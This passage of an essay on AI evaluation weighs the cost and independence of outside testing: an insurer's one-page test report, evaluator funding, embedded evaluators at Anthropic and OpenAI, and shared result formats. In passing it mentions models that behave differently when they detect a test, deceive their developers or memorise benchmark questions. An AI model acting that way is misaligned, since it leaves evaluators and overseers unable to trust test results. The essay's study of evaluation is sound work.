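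The insurer could put the equivalent on one page. The example below is entirely illustrative and uses a single run of the insurer's test, with all 400 replies graded by hand for $2,000.

| A report should state | Claims assistant |
|---|---|
| Population of questions | Random sample of customers' messages from the past three months, within three types of request. Messages with photographs left out |
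| Version | Model, instructions, tools and policy documents, each with a version number |
| Date | First week of November 2026 |
| Number of attempts | One at each of 400 questions |
| Result and error range | 80% overall, weighted by traffic (76% to 84%). Routine 85% (79% to 91%), account-specific 70% (62% to 78%), complaints 60% (50% to 70%) |
| Grader | Claims specialists, using written standards |
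| Known failures | Sometimes quotes an expired policy, and sometimes asks for documents the customer has already sent |
| End of validity | A new model, new tools, a change in policy wording or three months, whichever comes first |

Each line lets a reader check one of the assumptions. Someone whose claim depends on photographs can see that the result doesn't cover it, and someone with a complaint can see the 60% figure. A buyer can see from the error ranges that a score of 82% isn't enough reason to prefer another assistant. If a model judge had done the grading, the report would also need to give the judge's error rates and the number of human labels used to estimate them.

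The harness already records most of this, so writing the page would take the insurer a few hours. Customers need far less detail. The insurer could tell them, next to the chat window, that the assistant is usually right about routine questions but has made mistakes about which version of a policy applies, and that they should phone about complaints.

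## Who can pay for evaluation that the developer does not control?

The insurer produced everything in its one-page report. It chose the questions and hired the graders, and it would like the assistant to look good. Most results that AI companies publish about their own models have the same weakness. An outside test gives users evidence from someone with less to gain from a high score. OpenAI invites such tests and values them partly as protection against "self-confirmation".

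Testing a model costs outsiders more than it costs the developer. Outsiders usually pay the list price, while the developer pays only for the computing. The developer can also read its training records and has the results of earlier tests. Outsiders see only what the public product reveals, and they often repeat runs that someone else has already paid for.

### What outsiders pay

Academic groups, government institutes and journalists trying to test the most advanced agents now run out of money before they reach any technical limit, according to Hugging Face. A single run of GAIA can cost $2,829, which may be more than a graduate student's travel budget for a year. Testing one agent on PaperBench costs about $9,500, including grading. Comparing six models, with three runs of each, would take 18 of those tests and cost about $171,000.

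OpenAI made a cheaper version of PaperBench because many groups couldn't afford the full one. The cheaper version costs about $4,200 per agent, but it grades the agent's code without running it, so it can't show whether the code reproduces the paper's results.

Even HAL, a well-known public leaderboard, has had to choose between covering new models and measuring the old ones better. By April 2026, it had grown from 21,730 attempts to 26,597 and had paused evaluations of new models to work on reliability. Repeating the attempts would multiply a bill that was already about $40,000. During such a pause, anyone choosing among the newest models has to use other sources, often the developers' own figures.

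An open-ended investigation has no fixed price, because the evaluators keep thinking of new things to try. The nonprofit METR carries out investigations of this kind. Suppose a team spends $400,000 on API credits (prepaid use of a model by other programs) in six days, ten times HAL's bill. Two months at that rate would cost about $4 million, not including salaries.

### Donations, free credits and public money

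Few organisations could raise $4 million for one investigation, but METR possibly could. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. At this illustrative price, that would pay for at most 17 investigations and leave nothing for its other work, such as building new tests and reviewing companies' risk reports.

Donations let an evaluator choose its own questions and publish results that no customer ordered. They also pay for tools that others can reuse. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes Hawk, software for running very large evaluations. METR released it for free, and at least one government unit uses it. But donors can't buy access to a company's unreleased models, and training staff takes time even when there is money for it. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes someone, apparently from METR, as saying that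 independent groups feel "woefully under-resourced" for the pace of AI development and can't keep up with the assessments that companies and governments ask for.

Developers can lower evaluators' costs by giving them free credits. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided METR with access and tokens. Giving away $400,000 of credits costs a developer less than $400,000 if it charges more than its computing costs. But the evaluator's budget then depends on the company it is evaluating. If a developer disliked a report and withdrew the credits, the evaluator would have to find the money to pay full list price elsewhere or stop testing.

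Government institutes don't depend on the developer for their salaries, and AISI's cybersecurity tests show that they can pay for long runs. But unless a law requires access, they still need the developer's permission to see models before release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with the American and British institutes as voluntary.

### Evaluators inside the companies

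In September 2026, the leaders of several AI companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. This arrangement, called embedded evaluation, is meant to give evaluators the access they lack, and it also moves some of the cost to the developer.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic says the purpose is accountability. It can't publish everything about its safety work, since some details would help malicious users and others are commercially sensitive, so it shows them to evaluators who can publish evidence and conclusions. It also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplies the six METR employees with equipment and workspace.

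OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and involved four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo and Transluce have published a good deal about their terms, which are narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or period | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
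| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, training data, records and staff | A handful of models, selected internal tests and records of earlier runs |
| Control over the report | Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable | Transluce has editorial control |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information. Apollo can't use conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |

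Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* shows most clearly how the costs are divided. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot. OpenAI covers the computing and provides devices, infrastructure and workspace. The evaluator therefore avoids the list price for tokens but still has to pay its own staff. Six people working for four months, as Apollo's team will, would work about 3,840 hours. At the $75 an hour that the insurer pays a claims specialist, that would cost $288,000, and people who can assess advanced models probably earn more.

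Redactions are less damaging if readers know about them. Transluce will report which access it requested, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. It can take disagreements with OpenAI's staff to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the complete report. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also treats the right to explain the limits of Apollo's work as essential. Apollo can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said.

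OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

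By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were disputing what they had agreed. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the scope as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation. Whoever is right, the dispute shows that free computing is of limited use to an evaluator if the developer can still decide what is available to test. The dispute became public within three weeks of the announcement, which is some evidence that the right to speak about limits is worth having.

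### Are embedded evaluators independent?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. The essay came out in September, before Anthropic had published the terms. Gyges's main objection is to Anthropic's comparison of embedded evaluators with the government supervisors who work inside banks, because a bank can't send its supervisor away but Anthropic can end METR's access.

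Gyges also points to personal and financial ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It refuses cash from AI companies but accepts tokens, which Gyges considers a form of payment. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. That programme received its money from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects there was an understanding that the money would reach METR but concedes that this can't be proved.

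The last objection is about numbers. METR has about 35 employees, not all of whom evaluate models, and Anthropic has thousands.

Much of this is hard to dispute as a description of METR's position. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to decline the audit. But the evaluators' work may still have value, because people without these ties would also need access, and until recently they had mostly tested finished models from outside. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing comes too late and is too shallow. A model may do harm inside the company long before its release. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, which nobody can test by sending prompts to a model. And a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Apollo is one of the embedded evaluators, so it has an interest in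 this argument.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, reaches a similar conclusion and adds that working on the developer's premises allows stronger security. It recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter, which is far more than a six-week pilot provides.

The best answer to doubts about independence is to let readers rely less on the evaluator's judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence and method as they can, so that other scientists can draw their own conclusions. Outsiders could then see which evaluators are competent, and a company would gain less from choosing a friendly one. Cotra admits that readers would still have to trust that evaluators aren't lying. Cotra worked on one of METR's investigations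 and writes in a personal capacity.

Six people can't watch a company with thousands of employees, but they can check particular claims, and if they publish the evidence, others can look for what they missed. Publication doesn't solve the problem Gyges raises, that the developer can revoke access. Preventing that probably requires a law, or at least a contract that the developer can't easily end. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) itself warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

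### Sharing results instead of repeating runs

Outside testing would cost less if different groups stopped paying for the same runs. Hugging Face describes how a developer may pay for one set of runs, an academic group may pay to repeat part of it, an auditor may pay to test the versions it cares about, and a journalist may pay for a spot check. Most of them publish only a single accuracy figure. The next team can't tell which prompts or scaffold produced it, or which questions the agent failed, so it starts again.

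The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who study evaluation, proposes a common file format called Every Eval Ever. The format specifies how to record the details of a run and comes with programs that check whether a file follows it. Converters translate logs from popular harnesses, including HELM and Inspect AI, so a team doesn't have to rewrite its software. Dozens of contributors have put results in a public collection.

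Suppose four teams each need a set of runs that costs $40,000. If each team pays for its own runs, the total is $160,000. If the first team shares its results and each of the others can reuse half of them, the total falls to $100,000. The later teams could spend the savings on new work, such as repeats or reworded questions.

Hugging Face claims, in an article promoting the coalition's format, that using each expensive result twice would save more money than every method of shortening tests combined. The article gives no calculation, and the claim is doubtful because halving the number of runs saves about as much as halving the number of questions. Unlike shortening a test, though, sharing results loses no precision, and a team can do both.

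Reuse does weaken independence when the shared results come from the developer. An outsider can reduce this problem by rerunning a random sample. Take HAL's original 21,730 attempts, which cost an average of $1.84 each. Rerunning 5% of them, or about 1,087, would cost $2,000. Individual results would often differ by chance, so the evaluator would compare the two pass rates. If answers vary as much as those of the coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, with a W of 0.11, the standard error of the difference is:

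**√(2 × 0.11 / 1,087) ≈ 1.4 points**

The check would therefore have an 80% chance of exposing a score that someone had inflated by four points. It wouldn't expose a fault that both sets of runs share, such as a bad answer key or a model that has memorised the questions. Publishing complete records can make memorisation more likely, because the records contain the questions. For the same reason, private test sets can't go into a public collection, and the insurer's customers would object for reasons of their own.

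### What the buyer still has to test

A company that buys access to a model benefits from outside evaluation without paying for it. The insurer can't investigate whether its supplier's model would deceive its developers, but it doesn't need to if METR or Apollo does. Shared benchmark results can also help it decide which models to try.

None of these tests includes the claims assistant. METR, Apollo and Transluce examine models and the companies that make them, while the insurer's customers use a model together with its instructions, policy documents and tools. Commey's experiment showed that new instructions alone can do serious damage. No outside test of the model would reveal that damage, so the insurer still needs its own 400 questions.

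Customers might reasonably want an outsider to test the assistant as well. Suppose a consumer organisation writes and checks 100 questions at the insurer's cost of $250 each. All figures are illustrative.

| Expense | Cost |
|---|---|
| Writing and checking 100 questions | $25,000 |
| Running the assistant once on each | $50 |
| Grading the replies by hand | $500 |
| **Total** | **$25,550** |

Tokens cost so little for a product like this that free credits would save the organisation almost nothing. The insurer could help much more by providing test accounts with invented policies and claim files, because without them the assistant would have nothing to look up. With an 80% pass rate, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way, small enough to detect a badly exaggerated claim but too large to confirm the insurer's figure closely.

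The insurer could cut the cost to about $550 by lending 100 of its own questions. The organisation would then check the running and grading independently, but it would rely on the insurer's choice of questions and repeat any mistakes in the reference answers. The organisation would do better to select customer messages from the insurer's logs itself, after the insurer has removed personal data, and pay its own specialist to work out the correct replies.
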